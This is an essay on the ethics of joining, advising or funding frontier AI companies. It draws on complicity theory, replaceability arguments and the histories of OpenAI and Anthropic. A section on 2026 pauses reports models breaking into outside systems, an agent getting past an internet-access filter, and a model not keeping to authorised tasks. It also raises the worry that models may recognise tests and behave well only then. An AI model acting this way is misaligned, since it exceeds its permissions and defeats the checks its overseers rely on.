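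Side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover accepts that the scientist may be right to take the job if he has no influence, a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work. Glover refuses to rule this out with an absolute prohibition or with what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person may have to let lies come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that someone who follows this principle keeps his own hands clean while other people probably suffer as a result.

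But he also distinguishes between judging a decision and judging the person who makes it. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot, we may admire the quality that stops him and still think he chose wrongly. Critics of safety researchers who join AI companies could use the same distinction. Elmore called Joe Carlsmith a sellout, but critics can argue that he made a mistake without calling him that.

Glover's last, awkward conclusion is that even where the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to publicise it. He worries less than some critics about people abusing it, but a recruiter who tells every candidate that someone worse would take the job will certainly be wrong in some cases.

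### MacAskill's argument from replaceability

The philosopher William MacAskill is more willing to rely on replaceability. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he argues that it is often better to earn a high salary in a morally controversial industry and donate much of it than to earn less in a harmless one.

One of MacAskill's examples is an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and probably cause at least as much pollution. Taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. He says the people whom climate change will hurt most would all want her to take the job if they understood the situation. Her case therefore resembles Jim's. It is unlike that of a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others, because that patient would otherwise have lived.

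Sometimes taking a job changes who suffers. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades than her replacement would have, and so hurts different people. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be acceptable if she doesn't intend the harm, and if she either does less harm than her replacement would have or produces a much larger benefit. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

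MacAskill argues that even if Williams is right about George's integrity, many people have no deep commitment against the industry they would join, or have one that rests on a mistake. A campaigner, for example, may hate oil companies only because they warm the planet. If she could reduce warming by working for one, taking the job would fit her deeper commitment. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by doing so than he would have by refusing.

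MacAskill excludes from his argument what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp. He allows that causing harm may count for more than providing an equal benefit, in which case killing 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others would be wrong. He acknowledges that colleagues may corrupt an idealist. He also only ranks careers by how much good they do, and doesn't say that anyone is obliged to choose the best one.

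The hardest condition to meet at an AI company is doing no more harm than one's replacement, because an engineer who is offered a capabilities job is probably better at it than the next candidate. She could avoid this by working badly on purpose, as Schindler did, but that would require constant deceit, a problem Glover describes. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, has also become more cautious about the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable.

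Bias is also a risk. A critic of MacAskill on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that someone who donates her salary can feel wholly responsible for the good it does, but feel less responsible for the harm because she shares that responsibility with all her colleagues. An engineer who gives away half of her salary from an AI company could easily make this mistake. An alignment researcher needs MacAskill's argument less, since she can defend her job by arguing that the work itself lowers the risk from AI.

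### Imposing risk on people who have not consented

MacAskill's question about what the victims would want is easier to answer for extinction than for wheat prices. A trader may ruin one farmer and spare another, but someone who makes extinction less likely does so for everyone alive. Suppose an alignment researcher's work lowers the risk by three units but also speeds up AI enough to raise it by one. Each person is two units safer, so nobody can complain that she traded away their safety for somebody else's. (This doesn't hold for smaller harms, such as lost jobs, which affect some people much more than others.)

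But people might want her at the company only because the company exists, and still object to what it is building. Carlsmith thinks that even entirely selfish people would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later, after more safety research. If he is right, most people wouldn't agree to the present pace even if they cared only about their own lives. Some might agree to it. A patient dying of a disease that AI could help cure may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old wouldn't, but neither can consent for the other.

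We can't require consent for every risk. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. Most people accept this because the risk is small, they benefit from cars themselves, courts can compensate the injured, and voters can change the traffic laws. But AI developers impose a risk that some of their own leaders consider very large. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, and most of the world's people have no vote in the countries where the leading companies operate. Carlsmith thinks that ideally no private company, single government or international project would have the power to impose such a risk, though he is less sure that this is feasible if anyone ever builds superintelligence.

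The lack of consent counts most against people who add to the risk by making models more powerful. A pretraining engineer might believe that the cures AI will bring are worth the danger, but the people she endangers haven't accepted that trade. The objection mostly doesn't apply to an alignment researcher if she lowers the risk for everyone, because lack of consent is hardly a reason not to reduce a risk. But she has to judge for herself whether her work does that, and nobody she might endanger can check.

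### Taking part in a joint wrong

The arguments so far have mostly compared what happens if a person takes a job with what happens if she doesn't. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that this comparison leaves something out. Hundreds of aircraft took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, he notes, so the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed on the ground. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, nobody would be responsible for the firestorm.

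Kutz concludes that people who intentionally take part in a joint act are accountable for what they do together, whatever difference each of them makes. A participant is accountable even if she doesn't want the harm, as long as she does her task as her part of what the group is doing. On Kutz's view, a navigator on one of the bombers is accountable because he took part, even if another man would have taken his seat.

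Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), add that complicity comes in degrees. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and how central her contribution is. They also consider whether she acts voluntarily, whether she knows or should know what she is contributing to, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Sharing that purpose makes her more blameworthy, but she can be complicit without sharing it.

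They also think it can be right to be complicit. In 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to refugee camps across the border, where they took control of much of the aid. A doctor who stayed in the camps helped the killers regroup but also saved the lives of innocent refugees. Some aid workers stayed and others left, and neither choice was clearly a mistake.

These ideas apply to an AI company only if it is doing something wrong. Suppose a company is doing wrong by imposing a large risk on people without their consent, and three people help it.

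A pretraining engineer does the project's central work. She intends to help build the model, so Kutz would hold her accountable for building it even if ten other people could do her job. By Lepora and Goodin's criteria, her contribution is large, and she can hardly claim ignorance when her employer publicly warns of catastrophe. She shares the company's aim of building a model that might kill people, though she doesn't want anyone to die. Her best defence is to deny that the company is acting wrongly.

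An alignment researcher's moral position depends on what her work is for. If she tests whether a model will deceive people, and her results can stop a release, she is trying to prevent the wrong. But if her team's main task is to get the model ready for customers by a deadline, she is helping with the release, even if she thinks of the task as safety work. She may also know more about the danger than the engineer does, because she has watched the model fail her tests. That knowledge makes her contribution harder to excuse, even though she shares less of the company's purpose. She is probably complicit to some degree, but like the doctor in the camps, she may be right to stay.

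An outside adviser can choose what to help with. She contributes little or nothing to the wrongdoing if she tells executives that their plan is dangerous and explains why, but she may be more complicit than anyone on the alignment team if she shows them how to get round a safety rule that is delaying a release. She often knows less than an employee because the company decides what to show her, but this excuses her only if she has asked the obvious questions.

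### Carlsmith on duty and shared policies

Carlsmith accepts that a person might have a duty not to work at a harmful institution even if she would do good there. But he relies on his intuition that the safety researchers he knows in this position are acting rightly. If that intuition is reliable, he says, we can't conclude that these researchers are acting wrongly just by arguing that their company does net harm and that people shouldn't work at such places. Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity supports him, but only for people whose own work does enough good, which would exclude many capabilities jobs.

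He also considers an objection from decision theory. Suppose 500 researchers have similar training, fears and job offers, and each joins because she thinks one more employee won't matter. If each had instead asked what she wanted all 500 to do, they might all have refused. Some decision theorists think that when people reason alike, each should choose as if she were choosing for all of them. Others think each should follow the policy she would have picked before she knew her own position, such as which company would make her an offer.

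This resembles the question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover had considered and rejected. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist made chemical weapons, but little would change if every qualified scientist took such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Leaving other people's likely behaviour out of the description can also lead to disaster. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed.

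Carlsmith gives a similar reply when he considers whether this reasoning means that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some AI developers, he says, profess views that suggest they would race ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would be using, so Anthropic can't act as if it were choosing for them. He notes that some decision theories might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better judgement, but he finds this less natural.

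His reply shows that Anthropic can't choose for everyone, but Anthropic might still be choosing for some of its rivals. Suppose there are five companies and three of them reason alike. If all five race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the three stop, the chance might fall to 15%, because the other two have fewer rivals to outrun and fewer ideas to copy. In that case the three should stop, even though the other two carry on. But the chance might instead rise to 25%, because the two that are left are the most careless, and then the three should continue. So knowing that some developers would race ahead doesn't settle whether the others should stop. That also depends on what those developers would do with the lead, which we can't learn from decision theory.

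It is also hard to tell who would race ahead. Carlsmith, writing in November 2025, relied on what developers said about themselves. Holden Karnofsky had named Elon Musk as someone unlikely to want a slowdown, but Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for one in September 2026. People can easily say they would race or slow down and then do otherwise. A policy of stopping only if enough others do would allow for this uncertainty, so someone persuaded by the objection might have more reason to sign a conditional pledge than to resign now.

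A researcher deciding whether to join can ask what would happen if everyone in the same position made the same choice. For a researcher, that group is other people who do similar work, whereas for a company it is other companies. If all the pretraining engineers who fear AI refused, they would slow the field, but if all the alignment researchers refused, the companies might keep racing without them. The engineers therefore have a stronger reason to refuse than the alignment researchers do.

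Anyone who joins a company because she thinks it is more responsible than its rivals should worry that people who overestimate their employers can follow the same policy. If they all do, several companies will fill up with people who each believe their own is more responsible than the others. A better policy would be to join only if the evidence would convince a well-informed outsider.

### Doing the harm oneself

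80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case against someone doing work she believes would be harmful overall, even if others would do it anyway. It doesn't spell the case out, but Williams would say that she is responsible for her own actions in a way that she isn't for other people's, and Kutz would say that she would be taking part in the wrong. A rule against doing harm also has a practical benefit, because people who make exceptions to ordinary moral rules tend to judge their own case too kindly and can reason their way into doing harm.

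The charity's objection applies only to harmful work, so it doesn't rule out a useful job at a harmful company. Glover would still ask who is worse off if someone refuses. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die, and if George refuses, his children suffer. But if a well-paid engineer turns down a capabilities job that an equally good colleague will take, she may lose nothing except some salary. Even a weak moral reason is then enough to justify refusing. Her colleague's willingness to do the work shows only that she would do little extra harm by taking the job, and gives her no reason to take it.

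Refusing a job can harm other people far more when the job is to decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release and the next candidate would approve almost anything. Someone who turns that job down to avoid taking part in a harmful project is in much the same position as Jim.

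## Helping a well-meaning organisation whose technical direction is uncertain

A researcher may conclude that helping an AI company can be right and still be unsure about the one that wants her help. Its leaders speak seriously about the danger of AI, and it employs people she respects. But nobody can yet tell whether its way of building it is safe.

A researcher deciding whether to help has to ask whether the leaders mean well, whether their technical plan can work, and whether they would stop if it failed. She can easily answer only the first question and feel reassured about the others, because honest and thoughtful people seem likely to choose a good plan and give up a bad one.

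Suppose a researcher is certain that an organisation's leaders mean well. She gives their plan a 30% chance of working, and if it doesn't work, she thinks there is a 60% chance that they would stop in time. The chance that they build something dangerous and carry on is then 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. Her certainty about their motives lowers this estimate only if it justifies a higher probability that the plan will work or that they would stop in time.

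An organisation's good intentions do little to make its technical plan sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* gives the example of Google co-founder Larry Page. In Yudkowsky's account, Page rightly believes that it would be wrong to mistreat a conscious being because it runs on silicon, but he also expects a very intelligent AI to be friendly without any special effort. Together, these beliefs could lead him to oppose attempts to align the AI, which he might see as a way of keeping it in chains.

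Good motives help more with stopping a failing plan, though only with part of it. The leaders have to notice that the plan is failing, choose to stop, and have enough control of the company to enforce the decision. Motives mostly affect the choice. If the chances of the three steps are 80%, 90% and 85%, the chance that all three happen is about 61%. People who refuse to work for AI companies ask whether a company can notice that its efforts are failing and stop. This is a better test than sincerity because it covers all three steps.

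An organisation's leaders may mean well but lack the control to act on their intentions. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic asked whether investors would simply replace Dario Amodei if he took the company out of the race. Another reader answered that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats, so investors couldn't dismiss him on their own. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

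### What an adequate project would need

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote his list in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He had been complaining that there were "literally zero projects" such a researcher could join. He thought existing projects lacked operational adequacy, meaning that they were not fit to build a dangerous AI safely. He described several levels of performance, including token and adequate, on six dimensions.

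| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control is against trying to align AI | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can leave a dangerous result unpublished, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
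| Commitment to the common good | Leaders talk vaguely about sharing the benefits | Leaders have an explicit long-term aim for everyone's good, and put not destroying humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that AI won't just do as they wish, and have hired technical staff to work on it | A technical lead can invent deep new safety measures and has the power to insist on them |
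| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

A well-meaning organisation might be committed to the common good but do badly on every other dimension. Yudkowsky considered that commitment relatively easy to improve. He thought alignment mindset was the hardest dimension to improve, because people who are only ordinarily cautious can't recognise someone who understands the problem more deeply. An executive who sincerely wants the best alignment expert may therefore hire the most convincing candidate instead.

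Strength on one dimension doesn't make up for weakness on another. If a project with strict secrecy merges with a looser one, it becomes a closed group inside an open organisation, and Yudkowsky would rate the merged project no higher than the looser one. He also expected that the developers of the first very powerful AI would be unable to use it safely for at least a year, while someone could cause a catastrophe by removing its safeguards. During that time, a careful project would need both a lead and very good security. If the dangerous period is shorter, or if all the leading companies take similar precautions, a two-year lead matters less than he thought.

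Yudkowsky judged in 2017 that OpenAI was behind DeepMind on several dimensions but had better safety research, and that both were near the bottom on alignment mindset. A researcher today can't easily repeat the judgement about mindset, because Yudkowsky thought that in practice a project could get the right mindset only by trusting him, Nate Soares or possibly Paul Christiano. Someone who doesn't already share his opinion of these three people can't use that part of the list, but can still investigate who controls the company, how well it protects its models and what it publishes.

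Yudkowsky also suggested that a rich donor who wanted a serious contender to come out of OpenAI should screen its researchers and start a separate organisation with those who passed. Something similar happened in 2021, when seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, adding another company at the frontier, though no outside donor had selected them. Yudkowsky's list included a warning that a new project would lack the right mindset by default, which gives a donor reason to hesitate before funding one.

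### OpenAI's first plan and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Its founders' first plan relied heavily on distributing the technology itself. According to Yudkowsky, co-founder Elon Musk apparently wanted at the time to let anyone use and modify even a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI thought this was a terrible plan, because sharing the benefits of AI is different from sharing control of it. If each organisation that runs a powerful model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with ten such organisations and over 99% with a thousand. Even if the founders were as generous as they seemed, their plan could have made a disaster nearly certain.

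Open Philanthropy (2017) was less sure when explaining its grant to OpenAI. It said that broad distribution might reduce the risk, but might increase it if developers needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. It added that OpenAI's more recent statements were consistent with the second possibility, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI had changed its mind about an important part of its plan within two years, which is a good sign that its leaders could respond to criticism. But the change was easy to make, since OpenAI had no dangerous model to give away. The change also couldn't undo the founding of another competitor.

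When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said it would publish the principles for its next phase in the coming months. It published them that April as the OpenAI Charter. The Charter commits OpenAI to use any influence over general AI for everyone's benefit. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building general AI first, the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start helping it. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

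Soares saw the Charter as a good sign about OpenAI's culture, but he thought the harm from the company's capability work far outweighed such virtues. The clause about helping a rival is unusual, and honouring it would require a great sacrifice. But it applies only when a rival is succeeding, and OpenAI decides which rivals deserve its help. OpenAI could follow the clause faithfully and still never stop because its own safety plan was failing, which is the situation that worries refusers most.

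OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in October 2025. After reviewing the restructuring for a year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained regular meetings with OpenAI and a right to advance notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. A sympathetic researcher should give more weight to these terms than to the Charter, because OpenAI can't cancel them on its own.

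### What a $30 million grant bought

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, which gave it a chance to influence OpenAI directly. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the money.

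The foundation argued that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage high-quality basic research, analysis of future policy problems and, where he saw promising work to do, alignment research.

Critics thought Open Philanthropy's approval was more valuable to OpenAI than its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that the two organisations were mainly giving each other social approval. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who also advised the foundation on technical questions.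 These ties probably helped Karnofsky understand OpenAI better, but they made it harder for him to judge it independently.

How far the money sped up AI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would certainly have existed and would probably have raised money from investors sooner. Critics answer that research on new models is unpredictable, so with less money, OpenAI might have abandoned an experiment that later succeeded. The grant could have paid for nearly a third of OpenAI's work in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which implies a total of some $32 million.

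The board seat's effect is even harder to judge. Supporters say that Karnofsky made OpenAI's leaders spend time on safety and governance, and that confidentiality prevents a fuller account. Outsiders can't point to a decision he changed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

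Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. When a staff revolt brought him back, she and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts. Toner said the dismissal had concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

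People who favour engagement can say that it nearly worked. Directors who cared about safety had enough votes to remove the chief executive, and a better-prepared board might have explained itself and won over the staff. People who favour withholding help can say that the safety side held formal power for years but lost it within days of using it against the company's commercial interests. Both accounts fit the facts, and in both a board seat gave its holder much less control than the legal documents suggested.

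Open Philanthropy had planned to check its reasoning by reviewing the grant informally each year and asking, at the end of the term, whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk or whether the partnership was helping it become one. These questions were sensible, but the foundation didn't publish what evidence would lead it to answer no, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had passed a point at which it should have withdrawn.

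In September 2026 OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano, another safety-minded outsider, to its board and safety committee. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. That is a more definite power than Karnofsky's general brief to oversee safety.

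It is still unclear how independently the committee will act. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. Tyler Whitmer's interview in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* presents the committee as having real powers but leaves open whether it will use them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Like Open Philanthropy in 2017, he is relying on a chance to influence the company, but he has much less confidence in its present course than Open Philanthropy had then.

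### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's early supporters had reason to think it would hold back. Its public statements suggested that it was reluctant to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and some evidence suggests that early investors understood this as a commitment. It also made a real sacrifice by delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. It had trained a version by the summer of 2022 but didn't release one until the following year, after ChatGPT had come to dominate the market.

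Anthropic now competes to build the most capable models. Carlsmith thinks that if it broke a promise, that is a reason to trust its other promises less. But he finds it plausible that the company was sincerely reluctant and later changed its mind, which he doesn't regard as breaking a promise. This is fair to Anthropic's leaders, but it doesn't help someone who took a job there in 2021 because the company seemed likely to stay behind the frontier. Her work now contributes to a strategy she might have refused to support, whether or not anybody deceived her.

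Something similar happened with the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic pledged to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Critics later complained that it had trained models requiring the third level of safeguards before defining the tests meant to warn of the next level. They also objected when it relaxed its rules against theft to exclude employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Carlsmith hadn't examined these cases closely and thought the changes might have been reasonable, but he took them as a reminder that people can't rely much on a policy the company may rewrite.

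In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped the pledge to halt. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

Supporters can defend this as honest. If the company had concluded that stopping alone would do harm, it would have been worse to leave in place a promise it didn't mean to honour. The reasoning also follows from the case Karnofsky and others make for having a careful company at the frontier.

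Critics reply that the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close behind, which is the situation the new policy excludes. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing. It could lose much more when rivals are close, so that is when its executives most need to be bound by a promise. Several companies could also each decide that they lack a significant lead, and then none of them would stop. The revision may have been sincere, but it makes Anthropic less likely to stop alone if its plan is failing, as Anthropic itself said.

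### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both companies did stop some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It continued the rest of its training.

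OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times. The halt covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The tighter controls didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause on other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

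People who work at these companies can point out that each of these decisions delayed work worth a great deal of money, and that no law required the companies to make them. By the refusers' standard, OpenAI has now noticed trouble and stopped at least twice. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on its own tests before the public had access to the model.

Refusers can answer that the companies stopped for failures that anyone could see. The failure they fear most is a model that behaves well in every test because it recognises the tests, which would leave no break-in to investigate. The August halt was also short, and OpenAI released a more powerful model within weeks of it. OpenAI's willingness to stop again in September makes it look more responsible, but the fact that it needed to makes its technical plan look worse.

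### Weighing a dropped pledge against a costly pause

A record like Anthropic's gives a researcher evidence both for and against helping, which she can combine using Bayes' rule. The figures below are invented, but they show how much each piece of evidence should matter.

Suppose she starts out 60% confident that the organisation would stop when it should. It then drops a pledge to pause. She thinks an organisation that would stop has a 0.3 chance of doing this, perhaps because it wants more flexible wording, while one that wouldn't stop has a 0.7 chance. Her new estimate is

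(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%.

Later the organisation pauses some of its training at real cost. She gives this a 0.6 chance if it is the kind of organisation that would stop when it should, and 0.3 if it isn't. Starting from 39%, she gets

(0.39 × 0.6) / (0.39 × 0.6 + 0.61 × 0.3) ≈ 56%.

If she still gives the technical plan a 30% chance of working, her estimate of the chance that the plan fails and the organisation carries on rises from 28% to 43% after the dropped pledge. It then falls to 31%, almost back to where it began, after the pause.

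The result depends on how surprising each action would be from an organisation that wouldn't stop when it should. Suppose the pause followed a scandal so embarrassing that almost any company would have paused. If she raises the second likelihood from 0.3 to 0.5, her final estimate is only 44%. She also shouldn't count every announcement as separate evidence. Three pauses that each doubled the odds would raise her estimate from 39% to 84%, but if they all followed from the same series of break-ins, together they are little more evidence than one pause.

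What people say about an organisation is usually weaker evidence than what it does. Suppose an organisation that would stop has a 90% chance of employing staff who praise its caution, and one that wouldn't has an 80% chance. Hearing that praise would raise a researcher's confidence that the organisation would stop from 60% to only 63%. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to look for costly signs of a company's plans, such as large expenditures and corporate deals. Christiano wants outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

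The calculation doesn't show whether pausing after a break-in is good evidence that a company would pause for a hidden alignment failure. She might be 90% confident that it would stop after a break-in and 30% confident that it would stop for a hidden alignment failure. She should then keep two estimates, and the events of 2026 should mostly change the one for break-ins.

### When help reaches uses that the helper didn't choose

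Judging an organisation accurately may not protect a contributor, because the organisation can pass her work to someone else. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, asked mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematical reasoning. More than 60 contributed. When Epoch AI announced the test that November, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

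OpenAI had paid for the work, but many of the contributors didn't know. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. He also acknowledged that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI kept back for independent checks. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it had.

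A company can use a test without training on it, because engineers can compare two candidate methods by trying them on very hard problems with known answers. Some contributors may have been happy to help with that. But Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed heavily told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's special access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

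Epoch AI's good intentions did not protect the contributors, who needed to know who was paying, who would see their problems and what the recipients could do with them. A mathematician who had asked for written answers might have received an evasive reply, but even that would have been informative.

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other former Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do office jobs, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Epoch AI had received grants from Open Philanthropy, and many people in AI safety had valued its forecasts. Some of them were dismayed that expertise developed at Epoch would help speed up AI.

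The founders of Mechanize think that automating the economy would make people enormously better off, and they are more sceptical than most safety researchers about the danger. They did not abandon a hidden wish to slow AI down. Epoch AI didn't choose what its former staff would do. A donor could have been right about the institute and still have helped to train three people for a project she opposed, because the conditions she can attach to a grant don't extend to what people learn while spending it.

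Money is also easy to redirect without anyone leaving. Suppose a company plans to spend $5 million on safety research, and a donor gives it $10 million restricted to safety. If the company moves its own $5 million to capabilities, the safety budget rises by only $5 million and the donor has paid for capability work with the rest. An employee's time is harder to redirect in this way, although a company that gains a safety researcher may decide not to hire another.

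### Ways to contribute under doubt

A researcher who can't settle these doubts can choose work whose value doesn't depend much on whether they are justified. Suppose one project would do 10 units of good, but only if the company's technical plan works, and she gives that a 30% chance. Another would do 4 units of good whether or not the plan works. The expected benefits are 3 and 4 units, so the second project is better.

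Information security is the usual kind of help to offer, and 80,000 Hours recommends it even at irresponsible companies. Protecting a company's secrets also helps it keep its lead, so this work isn't neutral. But it is also on Yudkowsky's list, so people who disagree on almost everything else about OpenAI or Anthropic can agree that it's valuable. Tests for deception that work on several kinds of model are another reasonable choice, if the company lets outsiders use them.

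A researcher can also commit for a shorter time. Carlsmith describes his move to Anthropic as something to try, and says that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Before he started, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval to write about his own work there, but not about AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. A short commitment works less well for projects that take years, and is harder to keep when pay rewards long service. A fixed term has few drawbacks for an outside adviser or a donor.

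Before offering anything, she could ask the organisation to publish its plan. OpenAI's early change of course suggests why this helps. Its founders had described their approach, so critics could object to it, and the founders moved away from it. The best time to ask is before an organisation has hired its staff and formed its habits, because changing direction is much harder afterwards. A useful plan would list the assumptions it depends on and what result would show that one of them was false. Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project includes writing these assumptions down and monitoring whether they are true.

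A published plan can change, as Anthropic's policy did, so the condition should cover revisions. A contributor might ask for 60 days' notice and a written reason before the organisation weakens a commitment. Anthropic would probably not grant this to one engineer, but it might have to take the request seriously if it came from a large donor, a prospective director or a group of senior staff.

Red lines like those suggested for employees would also suit donors. Open Philanthropy's renewal questions would have been easier to apply if it had specified what evidence would answer them. It might have said that it would not renew unless OpenAI had a certain number of researchers working full-time on alignment, or unless its directors could point to a decision that the partnership had changed. Without agreed evidence, a funder who has invested $30 million and formed friendships can nearly always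 find a reason to continue.

Stopping points can also be too sensitive. If the researcher in the example had resolved to leave whenever her estimate fell below 45%, she would have left when the dropped pledge lowered it to 39%, even though the later pause would have raised it back to 56%. She could instead start a review when her estimate crosses the threshold, and leave if it is still below 45% six months later. That delay is acceptable if she works on security, where she is probably doing some good in the meantime. If she trains more powerful models, she should leave at once, because every month of waiting adds to the harm she is worried about.

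## Helping in private without endorsing in public

A researcher can't control what other people conclude from her help, even if she does only security work and agrees to stay for only a year. Suppose she has warned for years that AI companies are reckless, and a newspaper reports that she now advises one. Most readers won't find out what she does there. They will probably assume that someone with her opinions would help only a company she thought fairly safe.

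Whether they are right depends on how she chooses whom to help. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is careful. He expects a critic like her to accept a careful company's request 30% of the time and a careless company's only 10% of the time. When he learns that she has accepted, he should raise his estimate to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

But she might be just as willing to help a careless company, because its models need the work too. In that case, her decision gives him no evidence about whether the company is careful, and his estimate should stay at 40%. If she prefers careless companies because they need her most, his estimate should fall. He has misunderstood her reasons, so she can correct him by explaining them, as long as he hears the explanation.

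### Four combinations of help and support

Helping a company and supporting it in public are separate choices, which gives four combinations.

| Her choice | What she can gain | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Help, with public support | Access, goodwill inside the company, and a chance to steer recruits towards a careful employer | She lends her reputation to conduct she doesn't control, and may find it hard to take back |
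| Help, without public support | Influence on the work while she keeps her own opinion of the company | People may assume she approves, or, if she hides the help, may think her independent when she isn't |
| No help, but public support | She rewards a good practice and keeps her independence | Her praise may attract staff and customers to a company she thinks harmful, and she knows less than an insider |
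| No help and no public support | A clear message and full freedom to criticise | She loses access and any chance to make the company's models safer |

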